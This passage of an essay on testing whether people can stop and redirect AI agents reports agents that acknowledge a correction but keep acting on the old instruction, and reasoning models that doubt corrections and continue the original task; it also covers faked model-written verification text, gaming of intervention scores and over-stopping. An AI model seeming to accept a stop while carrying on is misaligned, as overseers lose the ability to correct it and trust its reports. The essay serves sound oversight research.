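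This benchmark is a good test of redirecting, which few others measure. One agent comparing travel times acknowledged a new starting point but left the old one in the map's "From" field, so its answer was wrong. A manager who read only the acknowledgment would have thought the correction had worked. But the benchmark counts actions until the task succeeds and doesn't count harmful actions taken before the agent changes course. An agent issuing refunds could make ten more payments in that time. The benchmark also tests only single agents, so it can't show whether an orchestrator passes a correction on.

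Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted models while they were still reasoning about math and programming problems. When the researchers cut off the reasoning early and required an answer, some models continued reasoning inside the answer, which could grow to ten times its normal length. Corrections that arrived late in the reasoning lowered accuracy by up to 60%. The model often doubted the correction and kept working on the original problem.

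Wu and colleagues reduced this doubt by adding a sentence, written as if by the model, saying it had verified that the correction came from the user. This fully solved the problem on the easier math tests. The same trick would be risky in a delegation chain, because a subagent ought to doubt a message that merely claims the manager's approval. The harness would have to confirm where the correction came from before adding the sentence.

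The experiments involved no tools or outside actions, so nothing had a commit point. They mainly used open-weight models because commercial services don't let outsiders interrupt a model's reasoning. The results are most useful as a warning that a model can appear to accept a stop or correction and still continue as before.

Joshi's catalogue of harness decisions comes closest to testing whether stops hold. It lists 30 decisions, each with rules a developer can test. In Joshi's assessment of the harness, 11 of the 30 items held, 14 didn't and 5 went untested, including the one on approval requests.

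A single counterexample fails an item, so each result is only a pass or a fail. This suits a stop button, where any leak is a defect to fix, but the shop can't tell from the results how often a leak would occur. Joshi wrote the rules, built the harness and scored the items without a second rater. A harsh result is more believable under those conditions than a flattering one would have been, but another assessor might still score the items differently.

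Joshi's most useful idea for other testers is to plant small mistakes in a copy of the program and check that the tests detect them. Joshi did this before trusting a set of recorded behaviors, for example by changing a retry limit from four to three. The shop could likewise disable the stop button in a test copy and run its drill, which is faulty if it still reports a successful stop.

### Drills and real faults

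People may perform better in drills than in ordinary work because they know someone is watching. Whoever plants the faults can also plant only the kinds they have thought of. Knight's staff, for example, would have been unlikely to plan a drill for a function the company had stopped using nine years earlier.

Incident databases can't correct for this yet. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that reports rarely include consistent information about what approvals an agent needed or whether it ran in the background. But the shop can use its own records. At the end of each month, someone could check a random sample of completed refunds against the original complaints and estimate how many wrong ones got through. If drills suggest that the manager stops 32% of the subagent's faults, but she stopped 4 in a month when about 36 got through, her actual rate is closer to 10%. The audit will miss some faults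 too, so even 10% may be too high.

### Gaming the score and stopping too often

If a company rewards teams for high scores, scores will probably rise whether or not intervention improves. A team could plant only obvious faults, log everything in a file that nobody opens, or define the commit point as later than it really is. It helps if someone outside the team chooses the faults and their timing, and if the company publishes the three factors and the types of fault along with the overall score. A buyer comparing two vendors should be especially wary of a single number, because the vendors may have run very different drills.

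The easiest way to raise the score is to stop everything. A manager who rejected every refund would score perfectly on deciding, but customers who were owed refunds wouldn't get them. The shop therefore needs to report how often she stops good work alongside how often she stops faults.

Interruptions can also make agents fail tasks they could otherwise complete. In the benchmark by Zou and colleagues, adding a requirement partway through made each model fail between one and five of the 165 tasks that it completed without the interruption. In these cases, the agents usually spent extra effort before failing.

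How often the manager should stop a batch depends on the costs. Suppose a stop costs the shop 20 dollars in delays and checking, and a faulty batch of refunds costs 600. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 20/600, or about 3%, so the manager should stop many batches that turn out to be fine. If a faulty batch of order lookups costs only 10 dollars to redo, a 20-dollar stop is never worthwhile. The shop can accept a low capacity to intervene in the lookup branch and focus its drills on refunds and e-mails.
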